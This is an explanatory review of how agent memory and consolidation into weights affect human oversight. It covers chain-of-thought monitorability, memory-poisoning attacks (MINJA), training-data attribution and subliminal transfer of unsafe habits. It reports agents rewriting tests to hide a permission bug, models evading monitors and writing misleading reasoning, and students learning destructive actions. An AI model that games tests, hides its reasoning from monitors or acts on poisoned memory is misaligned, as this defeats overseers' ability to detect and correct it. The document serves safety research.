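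An example from the paper, adapted here to invoices, shows how much a missing condition can matter. Suppose that skipping the check is fine for Supplier K and harmful for every other supplier. An agent that follows its notes exactly will do no harm if the note includes the supplier's name. If the name is missing, the agent's rate of harmful actions equals the share of invoices from other suppliers, which is 95% if Supplier K sends 5% of the invoices.

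A careful reader could have spotted many of the overly broad notes. Across 599 notes from the confirmation experiment, a model judge rated 93% as broader than what the user had said, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. But these ratings did not consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely. A reviewer could therefore tell that a note was too broad but not whether it was dangerous, and Liang and colleagues conclude that "text-only audits of notes are not enough".

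Some of the notes would also look sensible to most reviewers. After repairing outdated tests, agents often wrote that a file was frozen, so any test that disagreed with it should be updated. That was correct for the repairs. The researchers then gave agents 50 cases in which the frozen file contained a broken safeguard and the test was right. In 82% of runs with notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role, and agents with notes hid the defect in 33 of 60 runs. In most of those 33 runs, they rewrote the test to expect the faulty result, so a later fix would have made the test fail.

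Keeping an exact record of what happened helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases when given the raw transcript of the first session instead of a note. A transcript has the correct scope by definition, so the models must have misread it. Using a transcript instead of a note made almost no difference when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed and one of them was harmful, a task similar to approving invoices in bulk. Sonnet 4.6 then acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either.

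These results weaken the premise that overseers can rely on reading, but they don't show that weights would be safer. Liang and colleagues did not train any lessons into weights. They also designed their autonomy tasks to bring out harmful effects, and nearly all their models came from one company. Training would probably preserve the problem. In context distillation, a teacher that skips the check for Supplier L would teach the student to skip it too, and the reviewer would have no text to compare with the agent's behavior.

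### Tracing harm back to a note

A reviewer can not only read a note but also remove it and see what changes. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system for investigating agents after something has gone wrong. The paper tests the system against MINJA, an attack in which a malicious user gets false records into an agent's memory through ordinary conversation. In one setting, the word "food" in a multiple-choice question led the agent to give the wrong answer label. In the other, a shopping agent looking for a toothbrush bought the attacker's chosen product.

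The system replays each harmful event several times, leaving out one of the retrieved notes each time. A note's influence is

influence(m) = harm with all notes − harm without m,

where harm is 1 if the bad outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Take the invoice agent, which skips the second check 90% of the time with its note and 10% of the time without it. After a bad payment, the harm score is 1. Replaying the same invoice many times without the Supplier K note would give an average score of 0.1, so the note's influence is 0.9. Leaving out an unrelated note about date formats would give an average of 0.9 and an influence of only 0.1.

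This test can fail when two notes contain the same rule, because removing either one leaves the other in place, so both appear harmless. MemAudit therefore adds a second score, which is high for notes that contradict others on similar subjects. It ranks the notes by the two scores combined and removes those at the top.

With GPT-4o, this cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% on the questions and from 83.3% to 0% in the shop. Deleting the same number of notes at random left it at 74% and 87.3%. Replay alone reduced it only to 32% and 48.3%, so both scores were necessary.

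The method stops working when too much of the memory is false. On the questions, removal fully succeeded when 20% of the notes were poisoned. At 25%, the attack still worked 40 to 70% of the time after the cleanup, depending on the model, and at 50% it worked at least 90% of the time. By then, the false notes supported one another and no longer stood out.

The results also depend heavily on how much weight each score gets. The zeros for GPT-4o came from giving replay 60% of the weight. At 40%, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on the questions, and at 80% it succeeded 29% of the time. The researchers tuned and tested the system on the same two versions of one attack, so it might do worse on a new one. It also works only after someone notices the harm, and it works best with a log of which notes the agent retrieved.

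Still, testing whether one session caused a trained habit is harder. The company would have to train a second model without that session and compare the two. Even if each training run took only five hours, like one of Cursor's update cycles, checking 100 sessions one at a time would take about three weeks. MemAudit only has to rerun the agent with a file missing. But this advantage ends with consolidation, because once the company has trained on the poisoned notes, deleting them from the folder could leave the attack in the weights.

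### Notes that nobody reads

A readable note helps oversight only if someone reads it, and agents can write far more than people can check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents giving users large amounts of intermediate output faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

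*Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an investigation this year into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which hundreds of AI agents took part. Outside investigators went through 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. At an hour per transcript, the transcripts alone would take one person 32 working weeks. The AI agents that helped with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident. These were activity records, not saved lessons, but a large company's memory folders could present the same difficulty.

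Shorter notes would be quicker to review, but shortening them has risks. *Useful memories become faulty* tested agents that repeatedly rewrite their experience as written lessons. The same experience produced different lessons depending on when the agent rewrote it. An agent that kept a selection of its raw records and wrote no general lessons matched or beat every rewriting method in the tests. In Liang and colleagues' work, transcripts were also usually safer than notes. Raw records therefore seem better for the agent in many cases, but they give a human reviewer much more to read.

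Text can also become harder to understand. *When Memories Get Good* suggests training models to write and use better notes, with a penalty for length so that the notes still fit in the context. It warns of some risk that this would push models toward very dense notes that people struggle to read, but it does not test the idea. A reviewer might get little from a folder full of private abbreviations, even though it is still text.

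A company can have a review process and still get little oversight from it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviews in which the reviewers lack the time, evidence, authority or incentives to reach their own judgment. The reviewer in the invoice example had all four, and only one note to review. If she had 3,000 notes to approve by Friday, she would probably miss the word "always". She could still search the folder after something had gone wrong.

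### Weights were always opaque

Someone could object that nobody has ever been able to read a model's weights. On its first day, all of the invoice agent's accounting knowledge was already in its weights, and the company used the agent anyway. If that was acceptable, storing a few more lessons in the weights might not seem like much of a change.

The objection is correct about most of what a model knows. Overseers have never read that knowledge and have relied on testing a fixed model before release. But lessons learned on the job come after those tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions, so that by month six it is no longer the model that evaluators tested. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behavior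 this way if malicious users feed it bad data or it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

On-the-job lessons also differ between customers. If 200 companies each train their own adapter, there are 200 versions of the agent to test, and a general test of accounting skills won't include Supplier K. This is less of a problem when everyone shares one model. Cursor, for example, tests each Composer update after the learning is done, on the version that people use. Those tests can still miss a habit that nobody thought to test for, but so could tests of the original model.

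Written notes leave the tested weights unchanged and keep every addition separate. Timing alone doesn't explain the difference from weight changes, because notes also arrive after release and differ between companies, and Liang and colleagues' results show how much they can change a tested model's behavior. But if two companies start with the same model and their invoice agents begin to behave differently, a reviewer can compare the two memory folders and read what each agent has learned. If both companies had trained their agents instead, she would find millions of differences between the weights and wouldn't recognize any of them as a rule about Supplier K.

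## What does a chain of thought still reveal after a lesson is learned into the weights?

After a company has trained its invoice agent and cleared the memory folder, a reviewer or monitoring program can still look for the agent's reason in the chain of thought it writes before approving a payment. If the agent still explains itself there, the missing note may not matter much.

After a lesson is learned into the weights, a chain of thought is more likely to show a reviewer the steps of the model's argument than the facts it starts from. The design of today's models forces them to write out long sequences of steps, but they can use a fact without writing it down. Consolidation mainly moves these starting facts into the weights.

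### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The best-known case for reading this text is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations. Its argument depends on how information moves through a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above. At the top, the model produces a token. To use a result from the top of the stack in further thinking, the model has to write it down as text and read it back in at the bottom.

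Suppose the agent gets an invoice, priced in euros, that covers three partial deliveries and a credit note. It has to add up the deliveries, subtract the credit, convert the result and compare it with the purchase order, and each step depends on the one before. A model can do some of this in a single pass, but with enough steps it runs out of layers and has to use its chain of thought as working memory.

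Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. People can usually understand the text because the model first learned language by predicting human writing, and it tends to go on using words as people do.

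On easier tasks, models often think out loud even though they don't need to, which the paper calls a propensity rather than a necessity. This habit has been useful in practice because models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack". But a propensity can fade, for instance if training rewards shorter reasoning. The paper therefore warns that when a task could be done without a chain of thought, a harmless-looking one is not strong evidence of safety.

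Skipping the second check is a very easy task. The agent compares an invoice with a purchase order and approves it. Nothing in the transformer's design forces the agent to write down why it stopped there, and this was also true when it had the note.

### The same invoice before and after training

Take the $4,600 invoice from Supplier K, and suppose it had arrived while the agent was still using its note. The two records might look like this:

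| Part of the record | Lesson in a note | Lesson in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent opens the folder and reads the Supplier K note | Folder is empty |
| Comparison | Invoice matches the purchase order | Invoice matches the purchase order |
| Chain of thought | "The invoice matches. A saved note lets me skip the second check under $5,000, and $4,600 is under the limit." | "The invoice matches." |
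| Action | Approves payment | Approves payment |

Training has removed the retrieval step and the stated reason. Losing the retrieval step may be worse, because it was visible whether or not the agent explained itself. Opening a file is a tool call, so the log records it along with the text that came back. Even if the agent had written no reasoning, a monitor with the full record would have seen the note enter the context just before the agent skipped the check. With the lesson in the weights, the monitor depends on the agent to mention it.

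Everything in the shorter record is true, and the logic looks fine. A monitor that knows the company's payment rules could still notice that the delivery check is missing. It couldn't tell whether the agent had overlooked the check or learned to skip it, and it would have no reason to look at Supplier K's other invoices.

What the agent writes also depends on what the developers trained it to imitate. In context distillation, the teacher's response may include its reasoning. A teacher that writes "a saved note lets me skip the second check" could teach the student to write the same sentence even when its folder is empty. The reference to a note that doesn't exist would confuse the reviewer, but she would still learn the rule. If the developers train only on recorded actions, the agent has no such sentence to copy.

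A trained-in fact is more likely to appear in the chain of thought when the agent has to calculate with it. Suppose the agent has also learned that Supplier K's shipments tend to arrive 2% short and that the warehouse accepts this. On the complicated invoice, it might write "980 of 1,000 units delivered, within the 2% tolerance". The reviewer couldn't tell from the transcript where the 2% came from, but she would see the figure and could ask about it.

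### How much reasoning can stay hidden?

The argument that long reasoning must pass through text doesn't specify how long the reasoning has to be. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Opaque serial depth is the longest run of step-by-step computation a system can do without passing through something readable.

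To calculate it, the researchers treat the model as a circuit made of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. They mark the points where readable text appears, such as the tokens of a chain of thought, and look for the longest path between those points. The depth of a function f is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P),

where C can be any circuit of reasonable size that computes f. The minimum is there because an inefficient program can take more steps than the task needs. The limit on size rules out a giant lookup table, which could have low depth simply because it stores every answer in advance.

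A circuit can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, so making a model wider adds little depth. Extra layers increase depth much more, because a layer can't run until the one below has finished.

The shallowest possible circuit for a real model is hard to find, so researchers calculate an upper limit on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The limit is only 2.6 times higher for the larger model, though it has 27 times as many parameters.

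Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since published a more specific version, which it calls NLS depth. This version mainly adds a test for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce its tokens by training on material that people can understand, including computer code and images as well as prose. Developers may not add tokens or vectors that lack a meaning people can understand, or retrain the model to use ordinary words as a code for some other kind of data.

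Under this test, a chain of thought that has become garbled during normal training still counts as readable. Redwood chose this so that developers could work out the depth before training a model, when nobody knows yet how clearly it will write. A low score therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but the tokens may be hard to follow.

For a standard transformer, the organization gives this approximation:

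depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, the length is the number of tokens in its context, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the invoice agent runs on a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, the depth is

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880.

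Increasing the context to about a million tokens (2²⁰) raises this only to 7,120, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 from Redwood's detailed calculation. Both are far below Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, mostly because Redwood allows each operation in the circuit to do more. Figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

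Memory matters because it can connect one session to the next. Suppose the agent works through 100 sessions, and each session builds on what the last one saved:

| How the lessons travel | Longest run without readable text |
|---|---|
| Text notes | 6,880 |
| Opaque memories, each built from the last | About 688,000 |
| Training between sessions | 6,880 |

When an agent keeps text notes, the depth count restarts after every session because each one ends in something readable. If the agent instead loads a block of vectors, processes it and saves a new block, the count carries over from one session to the next. The figure in the table assumes one pass through the model per session, and more passes would make it higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the model and its context puts no limit on depth in such a system.

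According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. The chain of opaque memories would have a depth about 40 times that. Redwood considers such a chain concerning, but somewhat less so than a model that feeds its internal state back into itself at every reasoning step, because the loop through memory is slower.

### Why training between sessions leaves the number unchanged

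Redwood separates training during a task from training between tasks. This explains the last row of the table, which may look strange since nobody can read a weight change either.

Test-time training updates a model's weights many times while it works on a single task. Each update can carry information from the end of one pass into the next through the weights, without passing through text. In principle, a model could use the weights as a scratchpad for long private reasoning, so Redwood counts these updates toward the depth.

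Redwood worries most about systems in which developers also train the model to make its own updates more useful for the rest of the task. This training directly rewards the model for storing useful information in a form nobody can read. Simpler kinds of test-time training seem less dangerous to Redwood, and it accepts that a reasonable definition might exclude some of them.

Training between tasks doesn't count toward a model's depth. If it did, every language model would have an enormous depth, because developers create all of them through huge numbers of weight updates. Redwood treats this training as something a company does to a model, separate from the model's reasoning about a particular task. Training also doesn't count when the model helps to train itself, for example by writing the training code or practice data, as long as readable text comes in between.

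This makes sense for a measure of how much reasoning a model can do out of view before it acts, but it means ordinary consolidation doesn't change the depth. The invoice agent has a depth of 6,880 both before and after it learns to skip the check. Cursor's regular retraining of Composer wouldn't change the depth either, provided the updates fall between sessions. A developer could truthfully report a low depth for an agent with hundreds of lessons in its weights that nobody can read.

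Consolidation can also reduce how much reasoning an agent needs to write. Working out a rule from forty invoices may take pages of text, but once the rule is in the weights, the agent can start from the conclusion. Redwood discusses a related case, in which developers train a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in one pass, and notes that this leaves the depth unchanged. The transformer's limits force a model to write out long reasoning only when it has to do that reasoning afresh. Someone could have read the pages about the invoices when the agent first wrote them, but later sessions won't repeat them.

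The boundary between the two kinds of training is less clear for very long jobs. If an agent spends a month on one audit and trains on its progress every night, those updates happen during a task, so by default they would add to its depth. Redwood describes an alternative definition that would ignore loops as slow as one step per day or week.

### Can a model use a trained-in fact without stating it?

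Experiments from 2024 and 2025 suggest that models can often use what they have learned without mentioning it, though this depends on how many new facts they need to combine. If they always had to mention it, the loss of oversight wouldn't matter much.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. No single training example revealed which city it was. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, with no examples in its context and no chain of thought. In another experiment, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. The effect was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn something complicated.

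The invoice agent could likewise learn something general about Supplier K from forty approvals, none of which states a rule, and then act on it without writing it down. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because the models could often state the hidden fact when asked.

Balesni and colleagues studied how models answer questions that require combining two facts (*The Two-Hop Curse*, 2024, later revised as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*). They trained models on invented facts so that the models couldn't have seen the answers before. When the two facts came from separate training documents, the models could combine them with a chain of thought but did no better than chance without one. The models succeeded without a chain of thought when both facts had appeared in the same document, or when one fact was invented and they already knew the other from their original training.

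In the invoice example, the form of a lesson therefore affects whether it shows up in the text. Suppose the agent learns from one batch of training data that Supplier K belongs to the Marlow group, and from another that Marlow invoices don't need a delivery check. To connect the two, a model like those in the experiment would have to write something like "Supplier K is part of Marlow", and a monitor could see it. But if the agent learned directly that Supplier K's invoices don't need the check, it has no facts to connect in writing. The note in the example has this simpler form, as do many lessons that agents save.

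This evidence is useful but dated. Neither project trained an agent on its own working notes, and both used models now well behind the best ones. OpenAI has found signs that newer models can combine more facts without writing out their reasoning. If so, fewer lessons will appear in the chain of thought.

### Where monitorability stands in late 2026

In December 2025, the evidence was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could detect that the change had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps a model had taken or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

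Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and final answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. However, monitors did very badly in a test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear.

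The researchers also asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped, particularly when the original reasoning was short. The chain of thought behind the model's reply revealed more than the reply itself. A finance reviewer could likewise ask why the agent approved the $4,600 invoice, but that will help only if the agent has some access to what it has learned.

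In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting how well its models can control their own chains of thought, for example by avoiding a certain word while reasoning. A low score is good for monitoring, since a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to disguise it. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases where that reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

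Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall in monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out or played down the evidence a monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw the full record, which OpenAI's own monitoring relies on, generally did worse.

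Astra also had far more control over its reasoning. When its reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of cases. Sol had managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable because it came from longer reasoning, which is harder to control. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's November findings that Astra's successor is better at this in some tests.

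The change most relevant to consolidation is that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought. OpenAI cites tests by UK AISI which suggest that the tasks a model can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they would take a person. The transformer's limits still apply, but a model can now do more before it has to write out its reasoning. A two-fact lesson like the one about the Marlow group might no longer appear in the chain of thought.

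OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that the evasion findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Some of that difference could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehavior, because OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is harder to monitor.

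Researchers don't agree on what caused the fall. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture playing a significant part, and that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said only that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this doesn't rule out an effect on monitorability. The company has seen this control increase during reinforcement learning and is still investigating why.

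At Astra's launch, Pachocki said that understanding what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI is also looking at alternatives to reading chains of thought, including monitors that read a model's activations.

One of the Astra results closely resembles the Supplier K problem. When researchers added a patient's opinion to the prompt in a set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical reason, even when the reasoning was long. A monitor with access to the whole prompt could at least detect the patient's opinion, but if the influence came from training, the prompt would contain no evidence of it.

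Shorter reasoning could add to the problem. Dong and colleagues' model gave shorter responses as it trained on its experience. The researchers didn't test whether this made the model harder to monitor, and responses can get shorter simply because the model has stopped trying approaches that don't work. Still, in OpenAI's evaluations, monitors have repeatedly done better with more text.

The same kind of evaluation could directly measure the effect of consolidation, with training as the change the monitor has to detect. The main score in OpenAI's tests, called g-mean², is essentially the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. Suppose a monitor reads the invoice agent's chains of thought and identifies the Supplier K rule in 95 of 100 approvals that depended on the note. It also clears 95 of 100 approvals that had nothing to do with the rule.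 It scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If, after training, the monitor recognizes the rule in only 20 of 100 approvals that depend on it, but still clears 95 of 100 unrelated ones, the score drops to 0.19.

Those figures are invented, but a company could measure real ones by running the agent on the same invoices before and after training. It would need to have kept the old checkpoint and to know which lesson to test for.

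## Can saved notes and training logs replace the missing text?

A company could keep the old checkpoint, every note and every training example. A reviewer who wants to know what the agent learned could then read what the company trained it on. This is the simplest reply to the argument that oversight suffers when lessons move into the weights.

The reply is strong because training data is readable until training, so a reviewer can search it for words like "skip" and remove anything she doesn't like. But the reply holds only if investigators can connect a later action to the records that caused it, and if a person who reads the records can tell what the agent will do.

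### The chain of records

Between the first session and a payment months later, the company would need six kinds of record:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | What the agent saw and did | Whether the agent drew a general lesson from it |
| Note | How the agent worded the lesson, and when | Whether the agent's behavior matches the wording |
| Selected training example | That the lesson, or an action based on it, went into training | How much it changed the weights |
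| Training run | Which examples, settings and starting checkpoint the developers used | Which example caused which change |
| Checkpoint | How that version behaves, since anyone can run it again | Why it behaves that way |
| Log of the later action | Which checkpoint acted, and which tools it called | Which lesson it relied on |

Each record also needs a link to the one before it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents often drop these links when they condense their logs into general rules. ENGRAM keeps part of this chain of records, including examples for later training and a log of its decisions.

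### A false bill, a month after training

Suppose the invoice company keeps all six. On March 3, the agent processes the forty invoices from Supplier K and saves its note. On April 1, the company trains checkpoint 6 on 9,000 examples from recent sessions in run 7, which produces checkpoint 7. The company then clears the agent's memory folder. On May 1, a fraudster sends a $4,800 bill in Supplier K's name for goods that never arrived, quoting a real purchase order. The agent approves the bill without checking the warehouse's delivery record, which would have exposed the fraud.

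Investigators can reconstruct much of this. The action log shows that checkpoint 7 handled the bill, opened the purchase order and never opened the delivery record. Investigators run the same bill through checkpoints 6 and 7, 100 times each, with no notes. Checkpoint 6 skips the delivery check 10 times and checkpoint 7 skips it 90 times, so run 7 changed the agent's behavior. They search the training data for approvals without a delivery check, find 300 from Supplier K, and use the session records to trace them back to the March 3 note.

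But the search also finds 200 approvals for other suppliers from three days in March when the warehouse's computers were down and a manager allowed the agent to approve matching invoices without the delivery record. Those examples could also have taught the agent to skip the check. The company needs to know which set was responsible to decide what to leave out of the next training run and whether to change how it reviews notes or handles outages.

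The log can't settle this. The agent's chain of thought says only that the invoice matches, and run 7 blended all 9,000 examples into one change to the weights. The most direct test is to go back to checkpoint 6 and train it again without the suspected examples. The results might look like this:

| Training data | How often the new model skips the check on the false bill |
|---|---|
| All 9,000 examples | 90% |
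| Without the Supplier K approvals | 84% |
| Without the outage approvals | 86% |
| Without either | 12% |

Leaving out one set makes little difference because the other set teaches the same habit. Either set was enough to cause the payment, so there is no single answer to which one did. Tan and colleagues' MemAudit had the same problem with duplicate notes.

Training also involves chance, so the investigators should train each version several times. Training four versions five times each, at five hours per run, would take 100 hours. That is feasible after a serious fraud. But with 20 suspected sets of examples instead of two, there would be 2²⁰ combinations to test, or just over a million.

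### Estimating which examples mattered

Researchers have developed methods to estimate these effects without retraining, under the name training-data attribution. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested one of the most widely studied, influence functions. These estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. In simplified form, the score is

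influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where z is a training example and q is the later action. The gradient g shows how the model's error on that example or action responds to a small change in each weight. H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move in different directions. A high score means that training on z also made q more likely.

Another method, TracIn, leaves out H. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) explains that TracIn compares the two gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each result by the learning rate (the size of the training step) and adds up the products. A company that saved only the final checkpoint couldn't do this properly.

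Suppose a model has two weights, H and the learning rate can be ignored, and the gradient for approving the false bill is (0.8, 0.6). A Supplier K example with gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. An outage example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) scores 1.00, and an example about converting currencies, with gradient (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. The method correctly rules out the currency example, but a gap of 0.04 is a poor basis for choosing between the other two.

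For a real language model, H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does. Even an exact answer would vary with the randomness of training, and it could miss examples that matter only as a group, like the two sets in the invoice case.

To check the scores, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full set of text and one on the same text without a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They then tested whether three versions of the method could find what had been removed. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. They also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30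 to 55% of cases.

Agent logs will probably be a hard case because they contain thousands of nearly identical approvals, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) links redundant examples to lower accuracy. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weight in training.

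The choice of method can also affect the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company might do this to blame a supplier instead of its own manager. For now, these scores are best used to list possible causes, which investigators can then test by retraining.

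### Does reading the data predict the behavior?

Saved notes and training logs can mostly replace the missing text for the Supplier K habit. A reviewer who found 300 approvals without a delivery check could easily guess what an agent would learn from them. The effects of training are much harder to predict when they go beyond what the examples show.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether AI models could read samples of training data and predict whether the data would make another model behave worse in a particular way, such as deceiving or flattering people. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. On a test set in which training made the model's behavior worse in half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance.

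A more elaborate system did better. One AI model searches the dataset for patterns that could corrupt a model, and another rates how strongly those patterns push toward each failure. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings with how common the failure is and how prone the target model already was to it. The system was right 69.7% of the time, and it would score a case that went wrong as riskier than one that didn't about 80% of the time.

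So training data contains useful warning signs, although AI models reading it without help mostly missed them. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions and used datasets of only 1,000 examples. The forecasters were also told which failure to look for, and a reviewer at the invoice company might not know that.

The effect of a batch of data can also depend on what developers mix it with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that told it to care only about passing a grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. When the researchers mixed the same kind of examples with clean ones, so that only 20% showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% with the special prompt but didn't change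 with an ordinary one.

According to the researchers, the model associated the cheating with the task because the cheating and the special prompt always appeared together in the original data. Clean examples of the same kind of task without the prompt taught the model to associate the cheating with the prompt instead. Something similar could happen with invoices if a supplier's name takes the place of the prompt. A reviewer who checks training data one batch at a time could approve every batch and still miss what the model would learn from them together.

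Alarming content can mislead a reader in the other direction, by seeming more harmful to train on than it is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for web documents that activated the same internal features as misaligned behavior, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. An October study, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), also showed that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

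### Habits that pass through harmless-looking data

A reader has the most trouble when the data doesn't contain the behavior at all. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A student model trained on the lists can then become more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, although nothing in its training data mentions animals.

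In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether agents can pick up dangerous habits in the same way. They trained a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs such as reading files and producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, from "delet" to "trash". The student, which started as the same Llama model, trained only on the remaining plans.

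The researchers trained three students with different random seeds, then tested each one five times on each of 100 ambiguous tasks, for 1,500 trials. In each task, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student could either destroy something or take a milder step such as archiving it. In a second test, agents could look things up before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system.

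In one control group, the teacher had trained on random harmless tasks. In the other, it had trained on the same 150 tasks as the deletion teacher, but with a reversible action in place of each destructive one.

| Agent | Chose destruction first, single step | Chose destruction first, several steps | Destroyed something by the end, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
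| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because part of the single-step effect did not come from the teacher's preference for deletion. All the teachers wrote short plans, which trained the students to commit to an action immediately. When agents could investigate before acting, the control students behaved much like the original model, but the deletion teacher's students still chose a destructive action first 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action group.

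Results varied between runs. In the single-step test, the three students chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. The researchers then had another AI model check the filtered data, and it removed one plan out of 1,200. When they retrained the students without that plan, the average rose from 35.5% to 41.8%, and the lowest student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. The researchers take this last change as a sign of how much chance affects training. An investigator who removed one example, retrained once and saw a 19-point change could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

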